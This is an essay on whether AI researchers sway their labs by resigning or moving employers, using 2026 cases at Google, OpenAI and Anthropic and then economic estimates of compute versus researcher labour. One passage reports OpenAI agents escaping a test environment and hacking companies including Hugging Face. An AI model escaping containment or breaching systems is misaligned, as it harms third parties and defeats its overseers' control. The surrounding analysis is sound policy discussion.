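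More than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai on 27 April 2026 to refuse classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They wrote that on classified systems harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (Quartz, 2026). Google signed a contract with the Pentagon the same day. The contract lets the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful purpose, gives Google no veto and, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, requires Google to adjust its safety filters if the government asks. The contract also says the models should not be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts doubt that this binds the Pentagon.

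Turner left over the deal. In May, DeepMind's British staff began a campaign for a union (Nolan, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, 2026). A director resigned in June and accused management of having lost its moral compass (Collins, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*, 2026). In October, the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned and told Biddle that she could not work for a company that was going to help kill people (*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). She also told the BBC that she was in principle barred for life from criticising Google, according to a Chinese account of the interview (王, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, 2026). Google was still defending its contracts that month.

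### Why the 2026 protest failed

The cost of compute explains little of this change, at least directly. Nobody in 2018 expected the protesters to build a rival to Google. They could embarrass the company or take their skills to a competitor, and they could still do both in 2026.

The cost of building AI may have mattered indirectly. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven, told the reporter Beatrice Nolan that companies want to move money into AI and think it may replace engineers. She thinks layoffs and cost-cutting have left technology workers with less influence (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026). On this account, spending on chips has made ordinary engineers easier to do without, even as the few people who direct the largest training runs have become more valuable.

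The hiring market can explain the failure only if leading researchers are considered separately from everyone else. The market for leading researchers was far better in 2026 than in 2018. If scarcity were enough to give them power, they should have had more influence over Google than ever. The market was worse for everyone else, and most people who sign letters are in that group.

The 2026 letter also had fewer signatures, about a thousand by early May compared with 3,000 for Project Maven. But the later protesters had only days before Google signed, and a DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that many staff did not know about the deal because the company had never announced it. The lower count is therefore weak evidence that researchers agree less than they did, and agreement among researchers was Belfield's other condition.

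The politics had changed since 2018. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, and in response the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI and xAI accepted terms similar to those Anthropic had refused. Google could therefore tell its staff that competitors had agreed and that refusing was dangerous. The danger was new, but Google could have pointed to competitors in 2018 too. Fortune (2018) reported that AI researchers were already complaining that Microsoft and Amazon had contracts like the one Google was considering.

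Fear of the government probably mattered more to Google than the income from the contract. Reuters put such contracts at up to $200 million each, a figure IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* repeats. That is less than a tenth of what Google paid in the deal that brought Shazeer back. If money had been the only issue, Google would have had good reason to give up the contract to keep one or two of its best people.

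But politics can't explain everything either. OpenAI faced the same government, but staff objected, some customers boycotted the company and at least one senior employee resigned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then apologised for how the company had handled its deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Google dropped its weapons pledge a year before the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, and had already returned to large military contracts under the previous president.

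This points to a change in management's resolve. Laura Nolan said that after Project Maven, Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. When Google removed the pledge, staff no longer had a written promise to hold the company to. In a 2026 memo, the company told staff that it "proudly" worked with the US military. The order of events suggests that Google's leaders had already decided to accept such work, and that the treatment of Anthropic then made it much harder for staff to change the leaders' minds. Some limits survived, since Google withdrew from a Pentagon drone-swarm contest, apparently after an internal ethics review.

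The 2018 protest still had some effect eight years later. Turner quotes a New York Times report that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract under pressure from staff and might do so again. Dean and other Google researchers added to these doubts in March 2026 by signing a legal brief supporting Anthropic. Turner had recruited several of the signers, so he has a reason to favor this interpretation, but the newspaper learned of the officials' concern from its own sources.

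None of this shows what would have happened if the scarcest people had threatened to leave. Turner thought Google would not care if 100 research engineers resigned, but would care if a few stars did, or perhaps Dean alone. Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner collected about 250 signatures asking Dean to act, lined up several senior colleagues to back him, and drafted 25 pages of contract terms for him to take to Pichai. Because the final contract contained no binding limits, Turner believes Dean never threatened to resign, but that is a guess, since Dean could have made a threat in private that failed.

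Dean left in August, more than three months after Google signed, and has given no public sign that the contract was the reason. By then, Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months late and several top researchers had gone to competitors, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that insiders blamed DeepMind's troubles partly on the fight over defence contracts, along with the delays and departures. Losing scarce people clearly hurt Google. But as far as anyone outside the company knows, none of its most valuable researchers had threatened to leave over the contract while Google could still refuse it.

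## The case that leaving works without founding a rival

Researchers can also put pressure on their employer without buying any chips, by speaking to the press, joining a competitor, or threatening to move there as a group. People who think this is enough can point to September 2026, when leading figures at four AI companies called for a slowdown four days after a researcher resigned from Anthropic in protest. But a change that follows a resignation may have been coming anyway. Judging each case requires knowing what the person wanted, what the company did, and whether the departure was the cause.

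### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI's governance team in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly as its systems approached human ability. OpenAI gave departing staff an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company and from telling anyone the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his family's wealth.

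The news site Vox published the terms on 17 May 2024. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that the clause embarrassed him. Within a week of the article, the company told former employees they could keep their shares and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

Few resignations over AI safety have as good a claim to have changed something as Kokotajlo's. He wanted to be free to speak, and OpenAI dropped the terms within days of the article appearing, having shown no sign of doing so before. But OpenAI was also under pressure because its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike had both resigned that week. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as the blogger paddo (2026) recalls in *I Agree With Jacob*.

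The concession also required little of OpenAI, which gave up a way of silencing former staff but did not have to delay or test anything. Leike had wanted something more expensive, which was enough compute for his team's safety research. He wrote that the team had struggled to get it, and OpenAI broke up the team after he left.

Even so, the change gave later resignations more force, because people who leave OpenAI can now criticise it without risking their savings. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind published a letter asking all AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks. Some restrictions remain elsewhere, such as the lifelong bar on criticising Google that Liguori described.

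### Warnings without a demand

Several people left AI companies in the same week of February 2026. One of them, Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, published a two-page resignation letter about "interconnected crises" that went well beyond AI. He wrote that he had constantly felt pressure to set aside what mattered most, and he planned to study poetry. The letter made no specific demand that Anthropic's managers could agree to.

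Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced in the *New York Times* that she had resigned over the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers, but she expected the ad income to give the company a strong reason to break its own rules. OpenAI was already introducing the ads when she resigned, so her resignation came too late to work as a threat.

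Two co-founders of xAI also left that week, with friendly farewells. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* treated all these departures as part of one trend, and doubted that employees who "gesture vaguely at existential concerns" would be the ones to slow AI down. That doubt seems fair for February, when one person was worried about the state of the world, another about advertising, and two gave no complaint. A manager who wanted to keep all four would have struggled to find one policy change that would do it.

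### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. When he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he was leaving the industry altogether. He complained that the companies' safety work, which he did not dismiss as fake, could not withstand the pressure to compete, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

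Coxon tentatively suggested one measure in his sixth post, where he wrote that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, nonetheless objected that Coxon had failed to explain what anyone should do about the danger.

The resignation came in the middle of a tense summer:

- On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a test environment. They had hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. He later told a podcast that the world might have to pace AI development.
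- On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development.
- On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.
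- On 8 September, Coxon resigned. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.
- On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment, Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.
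- On 13 September, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

### Did Coxon cause the calls for a slowdown?

Most of what the company heads said in September had been said before. Amodei had signed the July statement, as had the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI had also said, in its own statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, that AI might one day advance so fast that the world would need to pace it. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, described the company heads as joining a call that was already gaining support.

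In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that two things had convinced him over the previous few months: AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, which was speeding up progress, and the Hugging Face breach had shown what a swarm of misbehaving agents might do. Coxon's resignation was not one of them. Amodei had a reason not to credit a departing critic, but both concerns predate the resignation.

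The commitment to evaluators is also hard to explain as a reaction put together in four days. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026), the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. A company would normally need weeks to agree internally to such a commitment, so the plan was probably well advanced by 8 September. Anthropic could still have brought the announcement forward.

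However, the July statement was much weaker than the September essay. The employees asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, not for any company to slow down. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause. Six weeks later, in September, Amodei was writing that companies must slow down. The reason for the change may have been the faster progress and the further incidents that came to light over the summer, or worry among his own staff, of which Coxon's resignation was one sign.

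Coxon probably had more effect on how fast the other companies responded. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, notes that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all agreed with Amodei within hours. The executives had spent the week answering questions about whether their products might kill everyone, so they had good reason to support a plan someone else had already written. But paddo suspects the companies had coordinated the launch, and if so, they must have started before the essay appeared.

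Trent is sceptical of the whole episode and thinks Anthropic uses talk of extinction as marketing and would gain from rules that protect its lead. This is a reason to judge the September promises by whether the companies keep them. It is a weaker argument against Coxon, who, according to paddo, quit before his first Anthropic shares had vested.

### Why this resignation spread

Leike's posts when he left OpenAI in 2024 got about 6 million views, and Sharma's letter got about 1 million. Coxon's warning was much like theirs, but his first post had reached 169 million views within five days, by paddo's count.

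Staff still at the laboratories publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger leads alignment research at Anthropic, which means working on how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. He replied within an hour and a half, according to time stamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right, that he himself put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Drake Thomas, also at Anthropic, said he would give up all his shares for a 1% better chance of survival.

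The 10% figure is Hubinger's personal estimate, not a measurement. The public had little reason to trust a young man who had just quit, and more reason to trust the people responsible for the work he was criticising.

Here one person's exit made it easier for others to use their voice, whereas Hirschman mostly treated exit and voice as alternatives. Many of these colleagues must have held their opinions for years. Once one person resigned and a senior colleague agreed with him, the next to speak ran much less risk. Anthropic could also hardly punish staff for a fear that its chief executive shared.

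Fear of speaking had not gone away entirely. akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatures on the day of publication and counted 1,134, of which 267, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. These signatories withheld their names even though the statement was mild and some of their bosses had signed it.

Coxon's timing and preparation also helped. The summer's hacks had made the danger easier for his readers to imagine than it had been for Leike's. The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, so he had planned the publicity. Any of these could explain why the posts spread, and because they all happened together, nobody can say how far the posts would have spread without Hubinger's reply.

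### What Coxon's departure cost Anthropic

The case is useful because Coxon had little of the power that the talent argument relies on. According to reports that paddo cites, he joined Anthropic only in July, so he had been there for about ten weeks at most. Anthropic could presumably replace him without much trouble, and he was not going to build a rival. Any harm he did to the company had to come from publicity.

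That harm is hard to find in the company's finances. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November. By the end of the month the shares had risen about 26%, and the company was worth over $1 trillion. Investors might have paid more without the resignation, but it did not deter many of them. A manager who saw this would have little commercial reason to fear another such letter.

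Pressure is more likely to come from politics. Senator Ted Cruz called Coxon's posts "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, though he had started it before Coxon resigned.

Governments matter because they can make every competitor slow down at once. Suppose a month's delay would cost a laboratory $500 million if its competitors carried on, since some customers would switch to their newer models, but only $100 million if everyone waited. If losing the staff who threatened to leave would cost the laboratory $200 million, their threat could not make it wait alone, but it could make it support a law requiring every laboratory to wait. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* similarly wrote that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone.

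Coxon did not get what he had asked for. He had raised the possibility of a ban on improving models, but Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Coxon had also objected to private companies making the decision, and Anthropic chose its first step itself. For these reasons, paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing".

This is too harsh. Evaluators who can publish what they find give outsiders information that a company might prefer to hide. Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the evaluators had started work by November. He also proposed a law that would limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI. The law would fall far short of a ban, but it would take part of the decision away from private companies, as Coxon had wanted.

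### A later resignation at OpenAI

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in early October 2026 and explained why in *The Atlantic*. He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants, with slow, careful planning and several layers of backup, so that no single human mistake could cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its test systems, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

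In the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, reports that the model had failed the company's own safety tests. If that fully explains the decision, and Robinson's resignation played no part, the staff who stayed and ran the tests did more to delay a release that week than he did by leaving. Robinson might answer that catching one failure does not replace the layers of protection he had in mind.

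### Leaving for a competitor

Most researchers who leave a laboratory over safety want to keep working on AI, and many move to a competitor they trust more. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports the most quoted figures on such moves, which come from the venture capital firm SignalFire. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

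SignalFire tracks careers through public profiles such as those on LinkedIn. This lets it cover a great many people, but it misses anyone who has no profile or is slow to update it. The ratios also don't show how many people moved, since 8 against 1 and 800 against 100 give the same ratio.

The sizes of the companies may explain part of the difference. If one laboratory has 3,000 engineers and another has 1,000, and 2% of each staff move to the other in a year, 60 people go one way and 20 the other. That is a ratio of 3 to 1, even though both groups are equally keen to leave. For size alone to produce a ratio of 8 to 1, OpenAI would have needed eight times as many engineers as Anthropic, which is probably more than it had. So Anthropic seems to have been the more attractive employer in 2025.

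Anthropic's record on safety was one of several attractions. Its staff told SignalFire that they valued the intellectual debate and the freedom to choose their own research. Developers also liked its models, and the company was growing quickly. Zeki's later figures make safety look even less important, because nearly as many people who left DeepMind went to Meta as to Anthropic.

OpenAI's known response to losing people was to pay more. When staff considered joining Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, the company reportedly offered some of them retention bonuses of more than $2 million, plus at least $20 million in extra shares. OpenAI could make these offers without finding out why people wanted to leave.

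### Telling a rival why it lost

Amodei asks people who accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. In his account, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. At a conference in 2024, he said about five candidates were enough, and that the other company would soon have a team doing the same thing.

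The method addresses a weakness Hirschman saw in exit. A company that loses customers or staff learns that something is wrong, but it has to guess what. If five strong candidates each write that they declined an offer because the company had no outside testing, its managers know what to change and can expect to recruit better after changing it. These candidates never worked for the company, so they did not strictly leave it, but it still loses talent because of its policy, as it would if employees quit.

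Amodei uses this as evidence for what he calls a race to the top, in which companies compete to be responsible. He benefits if people believe him, and when he describes the practice he doesn't name a company that changed or the policy it adopted. Candidates might also cite safety because their new boss asked them to, when they really came for the money. Fore reports that by November 2026 the average employee's stake in Anthropic was worth more than $40 million, so it would be surprising if money played no part.

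CA23 (2026) offers some support in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, which calls the company's approach deeply flawed but grants that Anthropic has probably made some competitors' safety practices better than they would otherwise have been. This concession carries more weight than a founder's praise because it comes from a critic, but it is one person's judgement about Anthropic's influence in general and doesn't credit recruits in particular.

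Competitors have adopted some policies after Anthropic did. Anthropic published rules in September 2023 for what it would do as its models became more dangerous, and OpenAI and DeepMind each published something similar within eight months. However, the British government had asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before a summit that November. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is a more direct case of copying, since he made it within hours. But he was responding to a public essay during a week of intense press attention, and there is no sign that job candidates influenced him.

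Researchers' complaints could well influence hiring managers, and it would be odd if a company ignored the same criticism from five people it wanted to hire. To confirm this, someone at a rival would have to say that the rival adopted a policy because candidates kept asking for it.

### Limits on moving between laboratories

Some employers restrict where their staff can go. DeepMind has reportedly held some researchers to non-compete clauses, which stop them from joining a rival for six to twelve months while it continues to pay their salaries. DeepMind employs many people in Britain, where courts sometimes enforce such clauses. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce them against employees.

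A paid year off is not much of a punishment, so the clause may do little to discourage someone who has decided to leave on principle. But it does weaken a threat to join a competitor, because it reduces what DeepMind would lose. DeepMind still has to do without the researcher's work, but the rival must wait up to a year for their help, and by then much of what they know about DeepMind's methods will be out of date. The clause doesn't limit the researcher's power to speak out, though a separate agreement might.

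Moving also requires a noticeably safer competitor. Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic in July 2026, and two months later he concluded that neither was acting responsibly. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger better than OpenAI's but were racing anyway because they trusted no one else to get there first. For a researcher who shares this view, changing employers puts no useful pressure on either company.

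### The threat to move OpenAI's staff to Microsoft

In November 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in order to get their chief executive, Sam Altman, back. The board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI had dismissed him on Friday 17 November, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. On Monday, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to run a new AI laboratory. The same day, employees published a letter saying that they might follow the two men to Microsoft unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. About 500 people had signed by that morning, and more than 700 of about 770 eventually did.

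Altman returned within five days of his dismissal. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, including Sutskever, who had regretted the decision and signed the letter.

The threat met every condition for successful coercion. The employees made a clear demand, and their departure would have destroyed most of the company's value. They plainly wanted to stay at OpenAI under Altman, so the board could expect them to drop the threat if it gave way. At the time, OpenAI was arranging a sale of employee shares that valued the company at $86 billion. If a mass departure would have wiped out nearly all of that value, and the directors put the chance of one at 80% if they refused and 5% if they gave way, the threat was worth about $64 billion by the earlier formula.

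Microsoft's offer made a mass departure likely. The employees' letter said that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Microsoft had the data centres where OpenAI already trained its models and a licence to use OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have resumed much of their work there. Without such an offer, 700 people would have had to raise billions of dollars for a new company or scatter among several employers, and the board could reasonably have expected most of them to stay.

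It is uncertain how many would have gone. Business Insider reported some weeks later that many employees did not want to work at Microsoft. But a threat only has to be believable to work, and the board could not test this one.

The offer also undermined the board's best reason to hold out. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told managers that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission of making sure that AI benefits humanity. That argument makes sense if a collapse would stop or slow a dangerous project, but it is much weaker if the same people would carry on the project at Microsoft, where the non-profit board would have no say.

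Nobody involved was trying to enforce a safety measure. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the board had not dismissed Altman over concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. By her account, the staff removed directors who were trying to supervise those processes, though most of the signatories could not have known this then.

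The threat shows how much power AI employees have when nearly all of them act together, but researchers would struggle to repeat it over safety. Restoring Altman protected the value of employees' shares, just before many of them hoped to sell some. A delay for safety would probably reduce that value, and fewer people would sign. Researchers would also need a company with enough compute to be willing to hire them. Microsoft wanted Altman's team because the team built successful products quickly, and it might have been less generous to 700 people who insisted on working more slowly. So the cost of compute matters even to a group that doesn't plan to found a company.

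### Who takes the place of those who leave

Opponents of leaving argue that a laboratory becomes more careless when its most demanding critics leave, as Hirschman's railway did. Suppose 20 members of a 30-person team would object to a rushed release. If 14 of those 20 resign, and one in seven of their replacements would object, the team will again have 30 members but only eight objectors.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people there working on the safety of future human-level systems had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He thought those who left had given up one by one, with no joint plan. In February 2026 the company also dissolved a seven-person team responsible for keeping it faithful to its mission. Coxon's remark that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" is consistent with this,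 since many of the colleagues who had internalized them were by then at Anthropic.

But there is no good measure of how cautious OpenAI's staff were before and after these departures. Its chief scientist, its chief research officer and several of its researchers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so some of its staff were still worried about AI. Even so, OpenAI began training its more powerful model a month later.

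The objection also depends on whether people who stay can influence decisions. Leike's team had struggled to get compute for its work before he left. If managers can ignore a critic or deny them compute, the critic's departure makes the laboratory only slightly less cautious. Staying is worth more for someone who runs safety tests that can stop a release, as OpenAI's tests did with GPT-6.1 Astra, than for someone whose memos are ignored.

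### How long attention lasts

A company can wait out a resignation if it expects the news to be forgotten after a week. The warnings of February 2026 had faded by the summer, but the September wave lasted longer. In October, Altman was still taking OpenAI's staff through three proposals for pacing AI, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, which predicted that the company would have difficulty getting all the leading developers to agree. In November, the White House backed steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, and Amodei published his outline of a law.

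Coxon deserves only part of the credit for this persistence, because new incidents and faster progress also kept the subject in the news. Each researcher can resign only once, so a campaign that depends on resignations needs a steady supply of people willing to give up their jobs. Kokotajlo stayed influential in another way. After leaving OpenAI, he started a small forecasting group that in 2025 published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how a race between AI companies could end in disaster. He produced it with a few colleagues, some donations and almost no compute.

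## Whether progress depends more on computing power or on people

Kokotajlo's forecasting group needed almost no compute because it wrote about AI rather than building it. Building better models takes both ideas and chips, and the first disagreement between the capital and talent views is over which matters more. If progress depends mainly on chips, a laboratory can lose researchers and keep advancing, but if it depends mainly on people, researchers who leave can slow their old employer and speed up a new one.

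### Researchers and chips as inputs

Economists model this kind of problem with a production function, a formula for how much output a set of inputs yields. In AI research, the output is better methods, and the inputs are researchers' work and the compute they use for experiments. The elasticity of substitution, or σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers' pay rose by 10% relative to the price of compute, laboratories would use about 20% more compute per researcher with a σ of 2, but only about 5% more with a σ of 0.5, because extra compute could do little of the researchers' work.

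Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. The table is for a hypothetical laboratory where researchers and compute matter equally at first, and which then buys ten times as much compute. It shows how much the laboratory's research would slow if a tenth of the researchers left after that purchase.

| Elasticity (σ) | Before buying the chips | After buying the chips |
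|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 5.3% | 9.2% |
| 1 | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 2 (substitutes) | 5.1% | 2.5% |

Buying chips makes researchers harder to do without if the two are complements, but if they are substitutes, it reduces the share of research a laboratory would lose if researchers left. Even the laboratory in the bottom row would lose about twice as much research in absolute terms as before it bought the chips. But its output would have more than quadrupled, and it would probably also lose more by delaying a model for safety. The percentage is therefore a better guide to how seriously managers would take researchers' threat to leave.

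The elasticity has the opposite effect on what researchers can do after they leave. A departing team can make progress with a small cluster if ideas can replace chips, but otherwise it needs a large one. In the earlier bargaining formula, if computing power and researchers are complements, the cost of replacing a researcher is higher, but the researcher is less likely to build a successful rival. The reverse holds if they are substitutes.

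### Two estimates from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to measure σ at leading AI companies. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could improve rapidly without more chips. In their model, methods of quality *A* improve each year by

θ × *A*^φ × *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ,

where *F* combines research compute *K* with labour *L*. The exponent φ captures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, λ allows for people duplicating one another's work, and θ sets the overall scale. If a laboratory keeps its costs as low as it can, its compute per researcher follows

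ln(*K*/*L*) = σ × ln(*w*/*r*) + a constant,

where *w* is a researcher's pay and *r* is the price of compute. The slope of this line is σ. Whitfill and Wu estimated it from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers over that decade, and the companies used far more of it per researcher. This gave a σ of 2.58, so researchers and compute looked like strong substitutes.

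But a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers want to test ideas at close to full size. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate, replacing raw compute with the number of near-full-size experiments a company could afford. These experiments had become more expensive because the largest training runs had grown faster than the price of computation had fallen. For example, if each computation becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows a hundredfold, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

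The two estimates differ because one treats compute as getting cheaper and the other treats experiments as getting more expensive. Both are fragile. Whitfill and Wu had no records of the companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. In effect, they assumed that every company had enough compute to run the same number of full-size experiments every year, which accounts for much of the second result. They acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

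The estimate based on raw compute also has problems. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make the inputs weak complements, though they call the results qualitatively similar. They also note that if the raw-compute estimate were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely.

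If the true figure is near 2.58, someone who leaves with know-how but no chips could make up for many missing experiments with careful thought. If it is near zero, that person can contribute little until an investor pays for a cluster large enough for full-size tests.

### How much of recent progress comes from better methods

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, provided some of the best evidence that progress depends more on people in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in models' abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Public estimates of the computation used had typically been too high.

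Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ operations, and co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The efficiency claim flatters Anthropic, but McCandlish also wants regulators to lower the training compute threshold for their rules from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, which he expects to affect Anthropic more than most developers. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov noted that because Anthropic said only "most", its largest models, such as Claude Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

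If a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. Anthropic spent an estimated $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025, so the final run of any one model was probably a small part of the total. Much of the rest would have paid for experiments, including ones that failed. A researcher who remembers what worked can skip many of those experiments, so that knowledge is very valuable to a new laboratory.

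Outside estimates also give methods a large role. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress to algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of many tests on one scale and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that cost $140 million in compute to train would cost about $23 million a year later.

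Estimates of catch-up progress, the fall in the cost of matching what an earlier model could do, are much higher. One analysis found that this cost fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. It still fell by a factor of 16 to 26 a year at several levels of ability that included none of the few unusually inefficient models that critics suspected were making the fall look steeper. A more serious problem is that newer models may score well because their developers tuned them to well-known tests or because the questions leaked into their training data. Many newer models have also been trained in step-by-step reasoning, which is a real improvement but may not recur every year.

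Fast catch-up gives researchers who leave little advantage over other competitors, because it helps them all. Someone who resigned from a leading laboratory a year ago could now cheaply match the model it had then, but so could many companies that never employed them. Such a rival would pose little threat to their old employer, since customers can buy newer models.

### Why a good idea still needs chips

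Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which require chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker made the same argument in 2025. On this view, measuring how much progress comes from better algorithms does not settle whether capital or talent matters more, because finding those algorithms also depends partly on compute.

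Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the two inputs limit each other: researchers need chips to test their ideas, and chips are wasted if nobody has ideas to test. He uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

This formula sets σ at 1, between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. If the formula is right, a breakaway laboratory with as many researchers as its old employer but a hundredth of the compute would improve its methods an eighth as fast. It would need more than 40 times as many researchers as the employer to keep pace. An employer that lost a tenth of its researchers would slow down by only about 6%, regardless of how many chips it had.

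Some methods also work much better with more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each piece of text, might save 10% of the compute in a small training run but 75% in one 100,000 times larger. Davidson was asking whether AI could keep improving itself on a fixed supply of chips, and thought this pattern made little difference to the answer because companies probably measure their progress every few months. It could matter more for researchers who leave, because they might move from one of the world's largest clusters to one a hundredth of the size, where the methods they know best would save much less.

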